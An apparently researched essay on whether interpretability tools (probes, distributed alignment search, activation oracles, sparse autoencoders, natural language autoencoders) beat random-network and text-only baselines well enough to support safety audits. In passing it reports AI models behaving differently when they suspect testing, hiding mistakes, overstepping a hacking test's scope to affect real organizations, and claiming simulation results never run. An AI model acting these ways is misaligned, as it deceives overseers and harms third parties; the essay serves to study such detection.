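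*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity at every stage of training for two properties, the length and the depth of grammatical dependencies. Both depend more on context than on the word itself, so the random labels are easier to read out than the true ones. Selectivity for both rose steadily during training, so the negative values don't show that the model fails to represent these properties. On other tasks in the same study, the test set contained only word sequences new to the probe. The control probe then did worse than guessing the average, which pushed selectivity above the real probe's score. For a similar reason, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, uses no control tasks, because its test words never appear in training and its probes can't have memorized them.

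A control works best when it blocks the particular shortcut a probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to separate a model's successful hidden states from its failed ones. Success rates differ by position in the text, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control therefore shuffled the true labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate the same. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

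*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used a weaker control for a question that matters more to safety, whether a model's activations differ between a test and ordinary use. Its probes distinguished a benchmark's prompts from real users' conversations with an AUROC of at least 0.7, while random directions stayed near 0.5 on all six models. But random directions must average 0.5 whatever the activations look like, because a direction that scores 0.7 is as likely to be drawn as its opposite, which scores 0.3. The random scores also varied little, which is more informative, but this control can't show whether the probe responds to being tested or to a difference in style between the two sets of prompts.

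### Searching for a causal variable

A probe can show that a property is readable from the activations, but not that the network uses it. Distributed alignment search (DAS), from Geiger and colleagues, is meant to establish the stronger claim. The researcher starts with a small causal model of the task. In one task, a network decides whether one sentence implies another, and the causal model has two yes-or-no variables. The first records whether the sentences contain a negation, and the second whether the key word in one implies the key word in the other. "She owns a dog" implies "she owns an animal", but negating both sentences reverses the implication.

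DAS then looks for a part of the activations that behaves like one of these variables. It learns a rotation $R$ that expresses an activation in new coordinates, and it swaps some of these coordinates between two inputs, called the base and the source:

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^T\big(M \odot R\,h_{\text{source}} + (1 - M) \odot R\,h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

$M$ is 1 for the coordinates to swap and 0 for the rest. For example, the base activation might be $(1, 3)$ and the source activation $(5, 1)$, with new coordinates proportional to the sum and the difference of the two numbers. Swapping the first coordinate keeps the base's difference of −2 but replaces its sum with the source's sum of 6, which gives $(2, 4)$. If the sum stands for negation, the network should now treat the base sentences as if they had the source's negation. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after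 which the network's answer matches the causal model's.

Since DAS trains the rotation to make the swaps work, it might succeed by accident in a large enough space. Geiger and colleagues tested this by running DAS on a simple network with random weights. *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, a 2026 post, reports that IIA was near chance for narrow networks but reached 0.64 when the hidden layer was 256 times as wide as the input. Geiger and colleagues did not run this check on their best-known result, for BERT on the sentence task, so the post did. It also ran the cascade from the saliency tests and tried two wrong causal models.

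| Condition | IIA |
|---|---|
| Trained BERT | 0.952 |
| Classifier random | 0.947 |
| Classifier and top two layers random | 0.699 |
| Everything random down to the layer where DAS intervenes | 0.551 |
| Whole network random | 0.339 |
| Trained BERT, shuffled answers to the swaps | 0.507 |
| Trained BERT, two made-up random variables | 0.503 |

The 0.952 is the best of three runs (the others gave 0.892 and 0.872), but the gap is large enough that this hardly matters, and DAS passes the test.

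The floor for IIA may be 0.33 rather than the 0.50 that the post treats as chance when it describes the random network as well below chance. The randomized network scores 0.333 on the task itself, which is the average F1 score of a classifier that gives the same answer to every question when the two answers are equally common. If the post computes IIA the same way, the random networks scored at or slightly above the floor. Separate runs on fully random networks gave 0.36 to 0.39. With the classifier and the top two layers random, the network can no longer do the task, yet DAS matches the causal model on about 70% of swaps (an IIA of 0.699). The lower layers are still trained and may well contain the two variables, but an IIA of 0.7 is clearly not enough to show that a network carries out the hypothesized algorithm.

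The post acknowledges that its wrong causal models were obviously wrong, and that plausible ones would be a harder test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives reasons to think the method might fail that test. It cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues that methods of this family can, in general, produce explanations for random networks, and it notes that a high IIA for one causal model doesn't rule out a high IIA for an incompatible one. The post's good result is probably due in part to DAS using only a rotation, which limits what it can fit. The post covers only one network and one task.

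### Describing activations in words

Several newer tools use a language model, the verbalizer, to describe another model's activations in plain English. An auditor could then ask what a model knows or is thinking about. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, 2026) tested whether the answers contain information that the input text alone would not give.

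The paper tested Patchscopes and latent interpretation tuning (LIT), which both use a language model, the verbalizer, to answer questions about a target model's activations. Patchscopes inserts an activation into the verbalizer without further training, while LIT trains the verbalizer to answer such questions. The questions came from earlier evaluations of these methods. In one example, the target model reads a text about the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency from the activations. As a baseline, the same language model received the text and the question but no activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy was 0.64 for LIT, 0.38 for Patchscopes and 0.64 for the baseline. On Ministral 8B, it was 0.61 for LIT, 0.27 for Patchscopes and 0.68 for the baseline.

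Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and had Llama answer the questions from this imperfect reconstruction. This method scored 0.82 on currencies, against LIT's 0.79, and 0.58 on athletes' positions, against LIT's 0.66. A verbalizer could therefore do well on most of these questions by recovering the text and using its own general knowledge.

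To separate the two models' knowledge, they trained a target model on biographies of invented people with invented favourite foods, drinks and games. The target learned these facts, but the verbalizers, which had never seen them, scored 0 on all six attributes. LIT's accuracy rose to between 0.15 and 0.33 once the verbalizer had also trained on such biographies. But a verbalizer with this training also produced the facts from the activations of a target that had never learned them. LIT scored between 0.12 and 0.45 in that test, where a verbalizer that reported only what the target knew would have scored 0, so an auditor would have credited the target with knowledge that only the verbalizer had. Some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers, but none of them can reflect what the target knew.

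Later versions have some of the same problems. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model on several tasks at once, including answering questions about a hidden system prompt and predicting the words just before or after an activation. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* finds that the oracles' answers are often too vague to be wrong, and confidently false when the oracles are asked for detail. It attributes many of the apparent successes to "text inversion", in which the oracle paraphrases nearby text.

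Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) partly defend the method in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing, but its AUROC was 0.83. It answered "No" almost regardless of the question, but how strongly it favored "No" still carried information. Another task was to explain why a model is about to backtrack in its reasoning. The oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last activation and 2.10 when given activations from the last 50 tokens. With the 50 tokens, it scored higher than a model that had the full text, so oracles can sometimes provide information that a model doesn't get from reading the text.

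Bauer and colleagues also report that even their improved oracles often hallucinate. They suggest asking ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight agree. In a test where the target model held a secret word, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases still had an answer.

The secret-word model is a planted-trait model, meaning that researchers trained it to have a known hidden trait to test whether a method finds it. Planted traits can expose misses as well as false alarms. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that an oracle built from a model trained to keep a word secret very rarely recovered that word. So when an oracle made from a copy of the suspect model finds nothing, that is poor evidence that the model has nothing hidden.

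*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, which resemble an SAE with sentences in place of latents. One language model describes an activation, another rebuilds the activation from the description, and training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. Training starts from Claude's written guesses about what the model might be thinking. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* replaced these guesses with entirely implausible statements. The resulting autoencoder rebuilt activations nearly as well as the normal ones, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. As with SAEs, good reconstruction doesn't show that the description is right.

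*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured how often descriptions of a model with one planted word mentioned a word planted in another model. This was rare, except for a few generic words. In one model family, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with other planted words. Even if it appeared in every description of the "book" model, seeing it would multiply the odds that the planted word was "book" by only $1/0.4 = 2.5$.

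### Attention and the statistics of the input

Attention maps, which show how strongly a transformer draws on each part of its input, have also done poorly when compared with baselines that use the input alone. Some biologists use the attention of Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, as a map of which genes regulate which. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026) used these maps to predict which genes change when an experiment suppresses another gene. Attention reached an AUROC of 0.70, the same as a plain correlation between genes. Simple statistics about each gene, such as how much its activity varies, reached 0.81 to 0.88 without any model, and adding attention to them changed the AUROC by −0.0004. In a second cell type, attention beat correlation, but the simple statistics again beat both.

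In language models, an attention head's output often points in a similar direction to the token's own contribution, its value vector. In Pythia-6.9B, the cosine between them averages 0.340. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (Basavaraj and Kumar, 2026) compared the same output with the value vector of a random earlier token and still found a cosine of 0.198. Across nine models, this background similarity accounted for 48% to 63% of the similarity to the token's own value vector.

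### A method that random networks fail

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, read concepts directly from the individual numbers in the residual stream, using only whether each is positive or negative. Let $p^+$ be the share of a concept's words for which a dimension is positive, and $p^-$ the share for the rest of the vocabulary. The dimension's score for the concept is

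$$\frac{1 + |p^+ - p^-|}{2}$$

so one that is positive for 90% of animal words and 30% of other words scores 0.8. A concept counts as discoverable if some dimension reaches 0.75. Nothing is trained here, which removes one common source of spurious results. The remaining risk is that, among thousands of dimensions, one will fit any set of words fairly well. Random sets of 50 words reached about 0.63 to 0.65 on their best dimension.

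| Model | Trained network | Trained embeddings only | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 175 of 175 | 175 of 175 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 175 of 175 | 175 of 175 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 168 of 171 | 163 of 171 | 11 of 175 |

SAEs did well on random networks largely through single-word latents. In the study by Nalagatla and colleagues, a concept has to cover many words, and a random network represents "lion" as no more similar to "otter" than to "Tuesday". When they searched for concepts without a prepared list, the only cluster they found in the random Mistral contained "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding".

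The middle column shows that the method finds nearly all the concepts in the embedding matrix, before any layer runs. So the random network may fail only because its embeddings are random, and passing the test doesn't show whether the method detects anything the layers have learned. A stricter null model would keep the trained embeddings and randomize the layers above them, as Heap and colleagues did in one of their variants. Another experiment in the study provides better evidence about the layers. Flipping a concept's signs while the model was running lowered the model's scores for the concept's words, while flipping other dimensions had no effect.

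### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis tests each of the many small volumes in a scan separately, and if each test has a 5% false-positive rate, about one in twenty volumes will appear active by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the mistake with a randomly initialized BERT. It correlates the network's activations with whether a film review is positive, and some of the correlations are nominally significant.

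A standard correction for multiple comparisons removes that error. The harder cases are results that are well above chance but no better than a random network would give. For these, the paper proposes running the whole analysis on $B$ random versions of the network and computing

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score on the real network and $T_b$ the score on random version $b$. If 7 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the real one, $\hat p = 8/101 \approx 0.08$. If none of 20 does, it is $1/21 \approx 0.048$.

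The paper applied this test to probes, using 100 random networks for each task. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random versions of BERT at any layer. Words like "awful" are probably enough for this task, and random layers preserve information about them. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than probes on the random networks.

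A third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The random versions of the model kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, which fell to about 38% after they passed through random layers. The trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings, and by the final layer they scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. The trained layers therefore add some spatial information, but a comparison with guessing would have credited them with much that was already in the embeddings.

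### Several explanations that fit equally well

A result can beat every random network and still be only one of several incompatible explanations that fit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers this the deeper problem. It treats an explanation as a statistical estimate, a simplified model $e$ that should answer some set of questions $q$ about the network. Its average error is

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

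with $D$ measuring how far apart two answers are. The researcher has to choose the questions, the kinds of explanation to allow and the measure $D$. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error.

The paper's example is a tiny network in which two units, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input $X$, which is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit here is a set of units that is enough to produce the behaviour when the others are set to 0. $A$ alone, $B$ alone, and both together all meet this definition. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle which one is responsible, because $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable.

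Testing more interventions helps. If we force $A$ to be 1, the network always outputs 1. The explanation "only $B$ matters" predicts that the output still follows $X$, which is wrong when $X = 0$. Forcing $B$ to be 1 rules out "only $A$ matters" in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both units. Preferring the smallest circuit would have ruled out this correct answer. Someone who had found only $A$ and switched it off to remove a dangerous behaviour would see no change, because $B$ would still produce the behaviour. Researchers have seen this in real language models, where other parts of the network compensate for a disabled part.

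The example is easy because we know which units to force. In a large network, backup pathways may operate only in some contexts, and finding the interventions that would reveal them is an open problem, according to the paper.

The paper also answers several objections. The first is that interpretability needs better methods more than it needs statistics. The paper replies that most improvements so far, such as limiting a probe's capacity or adding random baselines, were statistical remedies introduced one at a time. That is fair, though a remedy designed for one method's weakness, like the position controls for probes, can be more informative than a general comparison with random weights. Another objection is that a network really does implement some particular algorithm, and that researchers should aim to find it. The paper doesn't dispute this, but replies that the evidence then has to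 single out that algorithm. A third is that explanations should be judged purely by their usefulness. The paper answers that a benchmark of usefulness without a null model can also produce spurious findings like the dead salmon's.

It exempts exploratory work, where a later experiment can still choose between rival explanations.

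## Which comparisons a method should survive before it is used for verification

Exploratory work can tolerate a false lead because a later experiment will usually expose it. An auditor who signs off a model often has no later experiment, so someone has to test the method before the audit starts. Researchers have built most of the necessary comparisons for saliency maps, SAEs, probes and verbalizers. This section illustrates what each comparison contributes with a hypothetical tool that reads a language model's activations and flags models that hide their mistakes from users.

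### What a flag is worth, and what silence is worth

Let $p$ be the share of models that have the trait. The detection rate $d$ is the share of those models that the tool flags, and the false-alarm rate $a$ is the share of the other models that it flags by mistake. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{trait} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,a}, \qquad P(\text{trait} \mid \text{no flag}) = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)(1-a)}$$

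A tool's detection rate alone doesn't determine how often its flags are correct. Suppose that 10% of models hide their mistakes and the tool detects 90% of them. Out of 1,000 models, 100 hide their mistakes and the tool flags 90 of those. If its false-alarm rate is 60%, it also flags 540 of the other 900, so only 14% of the flagged models (90 of 630) hide their mistakes. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, it flags 45 of the other 900, so 67% of the flagged models (90 of 135) hide their mistakes.

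Safety arguments often rely on tests that find nothing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, where misalignment means aims or behaviour that conflict with what the developer intended. One of its four supporting claims rests on the company's own alignment assessment. The strength of such a claim depends on the miss rate, $1 - d$, where $d$ is the detection rate. If a tool has a 5% false alarm rate and detects a trait 90% of the time, a negative result lowers the probability of the trait from 10% to 1.2%. If it detects the trait only 30% of the time, the probability falls only to 7.6%.

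A test with random weights is necessary because a model acquires a habit of hiding mistakes through training, and a tool whose output doesn't depend on the trained weights can't detect anything that training produced. But the test doesn't measure how often the tool raises false alarms on trained models or how often it misses the habit. A random network is an unusually easy negative case, so a tool might flag none of them and still flag 60% of ordinary trained models. The test also can't reveal misses, because a random network has no such habit to detect.

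### Random weights at the trained scale

Training changes the size of a network's weights as well as their pattern. A method that only reacts to the size of the activations will therefore seem to pass a comparison between the trained network and the same network before training. A better control replaces each weight matrix with random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the trained weights, as Heap and colleagues did. Shuffling the entries within each matrix also works, and keeps its norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) exactly the same. At least one version of the control should keep the trained embeddings, so that the comparison isolates what the layers add.

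*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists some variants that take less compute. Researchers can randomize a single block, use a checkpoint from partway through training, or apply a random rotation to the activations at the layer they are studying. A rotation, such as one that turns $(1, 3)$ into $(-3, 1)$, preserves all lengths and angles, so a newly trained linear probe does as well as before. But a claim that one particular coordinate stands for a concept should fail, and so should a verbalizer trained on the original activations. If the verbalizer still answers correctly, its answers must come from the question or from its own knowledge.

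Before the test, the researchers should write down how far the trained model must score above the best of at least 20 random networks, rather than above chance. This margin should be larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same score. If the best random network reaches 0.70 and repeated runs differ by up to 0.04, a score of 0.73 for the trained model is inconclusive because the 0.03 lead is within that variation.

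A good method can fail the comparison with a random network. Binder and colleagues showed that a network with random upper layers still does much of what the trained one did, and Yona and Greenfeld showed that the correct maps for a trained and a random network can look alike. Noisy output can also let a bad method pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the comparison "a low bar".

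### Shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues retrained small image classifiers on shuffled labels, which is impractical for a frontier model. Researchers can instead shuffle the labels used to train the interpretability tool. If the tool scores about as well on those labels, its original score could have come from its own training rather than from the property being tested.

Shuffling the labels for a control probe should preserve any shortcut the researchers suspect the real probe of using. Suppose a probe learns to separate safety tests from real conversations, and 80% of the tests but only 20% of the conversations are written formally. With equal numbers of each, a probe that detects only formality is right 80% of the time. If we shuffle the labels across all the texts, a control probe reaches 50%, and a real probe with 82% accuracy seems to lead by 32 points. If we shuffle them separately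 among the formal and the informal texts, formality still predicts the label, the control reaches about 80%, and the lead shrinks to 2 points. The pass mark should be set against this stricter control, which researchers can build only if they have thought of the shortcut.

The probe must be able to learn the control labels, and they must not be easier to read out than the true ones. Otherwise, as some earlier probe studies showed, the gap between the probe's scores on the two sets of labels is weak evidence about the network.

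### A random explaining tool

Researchers can measure what a tool's training contributes by comparing the tool with a random version of itself. For an SAE, the comparison is with the frozen baselines, which came close to the trained SAE on some scores and fell far behind on others. For a verbalizer, it is with a copy that never trained on activations. When researchers steer a model by pushing its activations along some direction to change its behaviour, they can compare the effect with that of random directions of the same length.

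This comparison works best alongside the random-weights comparison. Suppose a trained tool scores 0.80 on the trained network, a random tool scores 0.75 on the same network, and a trained tool scores 0.55 on a random network. What the network learned then adds 0.25 to the score, and the tool's particular directions add only 0.05. For a claim such as "this direction represents concealment", the margin that matters is the 0.05, not the 0.25.

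When a tool and its baseline score the same, Chanin's broken SAEs can help show whether the tool is useless or the score is insensitive. The baseline must also have learned nothing, a condition the soft-frozen decoder did not meet.

### The text or the behaviour alone

Using an interpretability tool takes more effort than reading what the model wrote, so the tool should reveal something that reading would not. A fair baseline is a language model that gets the same question, transcripts and computing time as the tool, but no activations. If the audited model shows its reasoning, the baseline should get that too.

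If a trait shows in a model's ordinary output, finding it with an interpretability tool proves little about the tool. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) checked for this in models with planted traits by giving samples of each model's ordinary output to a language model that didn't know which trait to look for. Its guesses contained almost nothing relevant for most of the models. They were moderately good for one group, trained on invented documents to bring up submarines, so the researchers left that group out of their main results.

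To pass, a method should beat a text-only baseline by enough to justify using it. Researchers should also run the comparison on models trained to conceal something, because interpretability is most valuable when a model's words can't be trusted, and the text-only baseline will do worst in those cases. A tie on honest models therefore doesn't settle whether the method is useful.

### Repeated runs

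A finding that depends on an SAE's random initialization, or on how someone phrased a question to a verbalizer, is no basis for sign-off. To test for this, researchers can retrain the tool from different initializations, change the texts given to it and reword the questions. For an audit, the most relevant measure is how often the verdict changes. A developer might require that at least nine of ten repetitions end in the same verdict. Measures of agreement between SAEs should also be compared with the random baseline that Liu and others calculated, because some latents will match by chance.

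Repeating an experiment can give false comfort if researchers vary only what is easy to vary. Szablewski and colleagues retrained one family of planted-trait models with the training data in three different orders and found hardly any difference in how well their tools worked. Changing the training method, which a simple rerun would leave unchanged, made a much larger difference. A method can also make the same error on every run.

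### Planted-trait models

Testing a tool on models with deliberately planted traits can measure how often it misses a trait, provided the auditors don't know which trait to look for. Each of these models needs a clean counterpart, trained similarly on harmless data, so that the experiment also measures false alarms.

Early results looked promising. Szablewski and colleagues describe an auditing game in which teams with SAEs among their tools worked out a hidden objective that researchers had planted. But a trait is usually planted with a short burst of training on text about little else, and the researchers suspected that this made it unrealistically easy to find. They planted three harmless traits in two small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a trait involving submarines. They used seven training methods, including training on example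 conversations, invented documents, and pairs of better and worse answers. In the most realistic method, they mixed the trait into the data from the model's original preference training.

A trait might be easier to detect in some models because they show it more often. The researchers therefore tuned the training until the versions of a trait appeared at similar rates when a prompt called for it, nearly all within six percentage points of the most realistic version. They then applied activation oracles to the models' activations on unrelated prompts, and a language model that hadn't been told the trait tried to name it.

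Fresh models, called "students", also learned the traits, using only conversations written by a planted-trait model. The students had a different architecture from their teachers and showed the traits about as often, but the oracles were much worse at finding the traits in the students.

| Model | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained on the trait directly, average | 41.1% |
| Students, average | 16.3% |
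| Students of models trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of models trained on invented documents | 21.7% |
| Students of models trained on pairs of answers | 5.6% |

The version with the trait in the original preference training was also hard to read, at 10.8%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of specially written training data leaves a trace that the oracles pick up, while a student is trained only on ordinary-looking replies. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the oracles in some of the earlier successes detected the planting and not the trait.

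Other steering and word-based tools varied similarly, and no simple recipe made a trait reliably harder to find. Mixing an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and left it about the same in four. Using a language model to rewrite the data for the submarine trait changed the results even though the trait and its strength stayed the same. The SAEs gave so little usable signal that the researchers moved them to an appendix.

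We can treat the oracle figures as detection rates and assume, generously, that there are no false alarms. If 10% of models have the trait, then by Bayes' rule a clean report lowers the probability that a model has it to 6.1% when the detection rate is 41.1%, and to 8.5% when it is 16.3%. An auditor who had tested the tool only on directly trained models would overestimate how much a clean report lowers this probability, and neither result is low enough to justify approving a model.

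Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models that had a trait planted in many different ways, including student models, with the strength of the trait matched and reported. Their models have about a billion parameters and harmless traits, so the accuracies may not hold for frontier models, but the warning against relying on one way of planting traits probably does.

A developer must also decide in advance how many planted-trait models to use. If the true miss rate is $m$, a tool catches all of $n$ independent cases with probability $(1-m)^n$. The largest miss rate that a perfect record leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

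$$m_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This limit is 14% for $n = 20$ and 5% for $n = 60$, and getting it down to 1% takes about 300 models. A single miss among 20 raises it from 14% to about 22%. The same formula applies to false alarms. If the tool flags none of 20 clean models, its false-alarm rate could still be 14%. With 90% detection and a 10% prior, a flagged model would then have a 42% probability of having the problem the tool looks for, instead of the 67% above.

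The formula assumes that the planted-trait models are a random sample of the cases the auditor will face, but twenty models planted by the same recipe are a sample of that recipe only. Suppose a tool catches every directly planted trait but only 16% of those that arise the way the students' traits did, and half of real traits are of the second kind. Its true miss rate is 42%, and further tests on directly planted traits would never reveal it.

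### Models like the one to be verified

A tool that works on a small model with a planted trait may fail on a frontier model. Szablewski and colleagues found that replacing one small base model with another sometimes changed which training methods produced readable traits. Their best results came from comparing the model with its version before planting, and the tools often performed poorly without that comparison. Many frontier models have no such trait-free version, so a benchmark that supplies one gives the tool information that it won't have in a real audit.

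The closest available test cases are earlier models from the same developer that are known to have misbehaved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) investigates one such case, in which the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations. A tool meant to detect an intention to overstep should flag these nine runs and few of the other 34. It should use activations recorded before the model acts, because afterwards the overstep is visible in the transcript.

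Even a perfect result would be limited evidence. Nine catches out of nine are consistent with a miss rate as high as 28%, and nine runs of one model on similar tasks aren't independent cases. Known incidents are also probably easier to detect than the behaviour that verification is supposed to find, because somebody noticed them, and more data of this kind wouldn't remove that bias. Models with planted traits can be designed to hide them, which partly corrects for the bias, but these models are artificial.

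### When to discard a method

A failed comparison counts against a method only if the comparison itself works, which researchers can check on methods whose quality they already know. A test of dependence on the weights must pass the gradient in a linear model, where the gradient is exactly the weights, and fail an edge detector, which ignores the network. The parameter randomization test gets both right, but it also passes a program that draws random dots, so it can justify rejecting a method but not approving one. An SAE benchmark that gives a shuffled decoder full marks, as three of Chanin's six did, can't support any claim about the decoder's directions.

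The comparison also has to fit the intended use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways an interpretability finding can go wrong: the estimate may be noisy, even the best available explanation may fit badly, several incompatible explanations may fit equally well, or the researchers may have measured something other than what they claim. For example, they may treat a probe that can read a concept from the activations as evidence that the network computes it. Comparisons with random networks mostly help with this last problem, and repeated runs help with noise. Neither can decide between rival explanations, because that requires more targeted interventions on the network.

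Researchers should reject a method for a particular use if it fails a comparison that is relevant to that use and has already separated methods known to be good from methods known to be bad. They should fix the margin for passing in advance. They should approve a method for verification only if it has passed every comparison relevant to that use, on models like the one to be verified.

Many methods will neither fail these tests nor pass enough of them to be used for verification. A tool that has caught all five planted traits, for example, could still have a miss rate as high as 45%. Developers can keep using such a tool for exploration while they test it further, but if it finds no problem, they shouldn't cite that as evidence of safety.

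The same tool can also deserve different verdicts for different uses. Take one that detects only 16% of traits but has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. With a 10% prior, a flag raises the probability of the trait to about 95%, while silence lowers it to 8.5%. This tool is good for raising alarms and useless for clearing a model. (Showing that the false-alarm rate is so low would take about 3,000 clean cases without an error, which is feasible if the cases are transcripts and hardly feasible if they are separately trained models.)

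### Stricter and looser rules

One argument for strictness is that developers can try many tools. If ten useless tools each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Lowering each tool's chance to 0.5% reduces this to about 5%. Another argument is that if a method is only tested for a stated use, its supporters can answer every failure by stating a narrower use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that its own framework doesn't stop researchers from choosing a task that favours their explanation, and asks only that they report the choice. Writing down the use before the test partly addresses this problem.

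One argument for leniency is that the tests themselves have been flawed. The 2018 experiments had a bug that exaggerated one method's failure, the similarity measures rewarded noise, and the abstract of the first paper on frozen baselines overstated its results. Anyone who had discarded methods on the first result would have been wrong about some of them. Weak tools can also be useful in combination. If two tools each miss 30% of cases and their errors are independent, both will miss only 9%. But if they tend to miss the same cases, the combined rate can stay at 30%, and this may well happen with tools that read the same activations of the same model. Developers would therefore also have to measure the combined rate on planted-trait models.

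A more radical objection is that these comparisons don't matter as long as the tool is useful. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind has moved toward this view and proposes to validate tools on concrete proxy tasks instead of asking whether they reverse-engineer the network. In a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, subtracting a direction associated with awareness of being tested from the model's activations raised its measured rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to 8%. This result is useful even if nobody can say exactly what the direction represents.

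The pragmatic view works well where usefulness shows quickly. If a tool helps an engineer find a bug, the engineer can fix it and see the program run. An auditor who clears a model gets no such signal, because a correct all-clear and a missed trait look the same until something goes wrong. A verification tool's usefulness therefore has to be measured on cases with known answers, which means planted-trait models and past incidents. So a consistent pragmatist needs much the same comparisons, but could reasonably skip the random-weight test for a tool with a good record on those cases. Even the Sonnet result needs a control, because steering with a random vector of the same length might also disturb the model enough to change its behaviour.

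When a method used for verification flags nothing, I see no alternative to the stricter rule, because nothing else in the audit will correct a miss. A looser rule is reasonable for flags, since somebody can check whether each one is right.

### What laboratories report

In February 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety document that accompanied the model, that it had experimented with activation oracles, SAE features and attribution graphs (diagrams of which internal features contribute to an output) as practical tools for investigating the model. According to a passage from the card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, especially compliance with harmful instructions. Anthropic considered two explanations. The model may behave worse when it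 doesn't suspect a test, or the suspicion may be part of how it recognizes attempts at misuse, in which case it would be present in real use too. Comparing the model with and without the suppression can't show which explanation is right.

*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview, lists SAE features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The researchers identified the causally important features using gradient attributions, which are closely related to the saliency methods tested in 2018. Labels like these need to be checked against the text that activates the features, because a latent in one random network was labelled as authority over something but turned out to respond to the string "Stark".

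Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a useful negative comparison. On evaluation transcripts, the descriptions showed awareness of being tested even when the model hardly ever mentioned it, but they did so on less than 1% of real conversations with users. A tool that described everything as a test would have done so for the conversations too. However, the evaluations are invented scenarios, including one about blackmail, and a reader could often tell them from everyday conversations. A verbalizer that inferred "this is a test" from the text would therefore produce the same pattern. Running the same comparison with a language model that sees only the text would show how much of the difference the activations explain.

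Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a Claude-based investigator that read transcripts together with descriptions of the model's activations and looked for places where the internal state differed from what the model said. Behavioural monitoring had already flagged these transcripts as concerning. Claude grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed the groups. The card lists ten patterns, including leaving out a caveat the model considers important and acting as if a hidden grader were checking its work. It concludes that the patterns are consistent with earlier models and that none indicates a significant misalignment concern.

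The card reports only one comparison for this analysis, which is with earlier models. It reports no run of the investigator on unflagged transcripts, which would give a false-alarm rate, or on a model with a planted trait, which would give a miss rate. All the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, not the released version. The analysis is a reasonable way to find things to look into. But the conclusion that nothing serious turned up is a verification claim, and the analysis doesn't show how often the investigator would have missed something serious.

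One of the card's two detailed examples shows why a text-only baseline matters. In a chat where it could not run code, the model wrote that one version of a game strategy "wins decisively" in its runs. According to the activation descriptions, it had never run the simulation and was inventing the result, but anyone can infer that from the transcript. The descriptions add that the model knew this, which a verbalizer could have guessed from the same text. In the other example, a conversation lasting many simulated months, the model supported a user who had become dependent on it. The conversation was described as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. That is more informative, but a text-only reader might also find such a conversation artificial.

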